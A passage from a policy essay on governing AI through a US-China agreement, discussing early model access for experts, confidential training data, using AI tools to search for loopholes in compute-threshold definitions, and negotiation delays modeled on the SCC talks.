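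Experts also need to see models before the public does. The 30 days of early access that American companies can already offer their government are long enough to test a model for a dangerous skill, but not to rewrite a rule. At Ho's rate, training efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.2 in 30 days. A commission that took six months to change a definition would need to hear about new methods while companies were still developing them.

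Testing a model also doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. The evaluation specialist could learn a lot from early access, but the training specialist would need confidential figures on computing, data and any larger models whose answers were used in training. American companies would probably want a promise that the delegation wouldn't disclose these figures in its talks with China. The training specialist could then use them to judge whether a definition was obsolete, but might have to rely on public evidence to argue for a new one.

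The experts could use AI themselves. A model could search years of minutes for every earlier use of a term, or compare the English and Chinese texts after each change. It could also look for ways around a draft definition, such as training designs that stay under the limit but defeat the limit's purpose. It could propose hundreds of these for the group to check, many more than the five or so that people might think of in an afternoon.

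The delegation would have to run such a tool on its own secure computers, because the delegation's drafts and instructions would be secret. The delegation should also test proposed loopholes with models from more than one developer, because a company has an interest in the rules that bind it and a model may share blind spots with the system it is helping to regulate. People should still make the final comparison of the texts in the two languages, since they can ask the other delegation what it meant.

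Faster drafting would shorten only part of the delay. If the SCC's delegations had done the same work without breaks, it would have taken 169 days, and a compute threshold would have become outdated by a factor of 2.9 at Ho's rate, instead of 12. But even in session the delegations had to wait for instructions from their capitals, and Graybeal spent the first 16 days of the third session without any. Standing permission to change a figure within set limits would have shortened that wait, but a drafting tool would not have.
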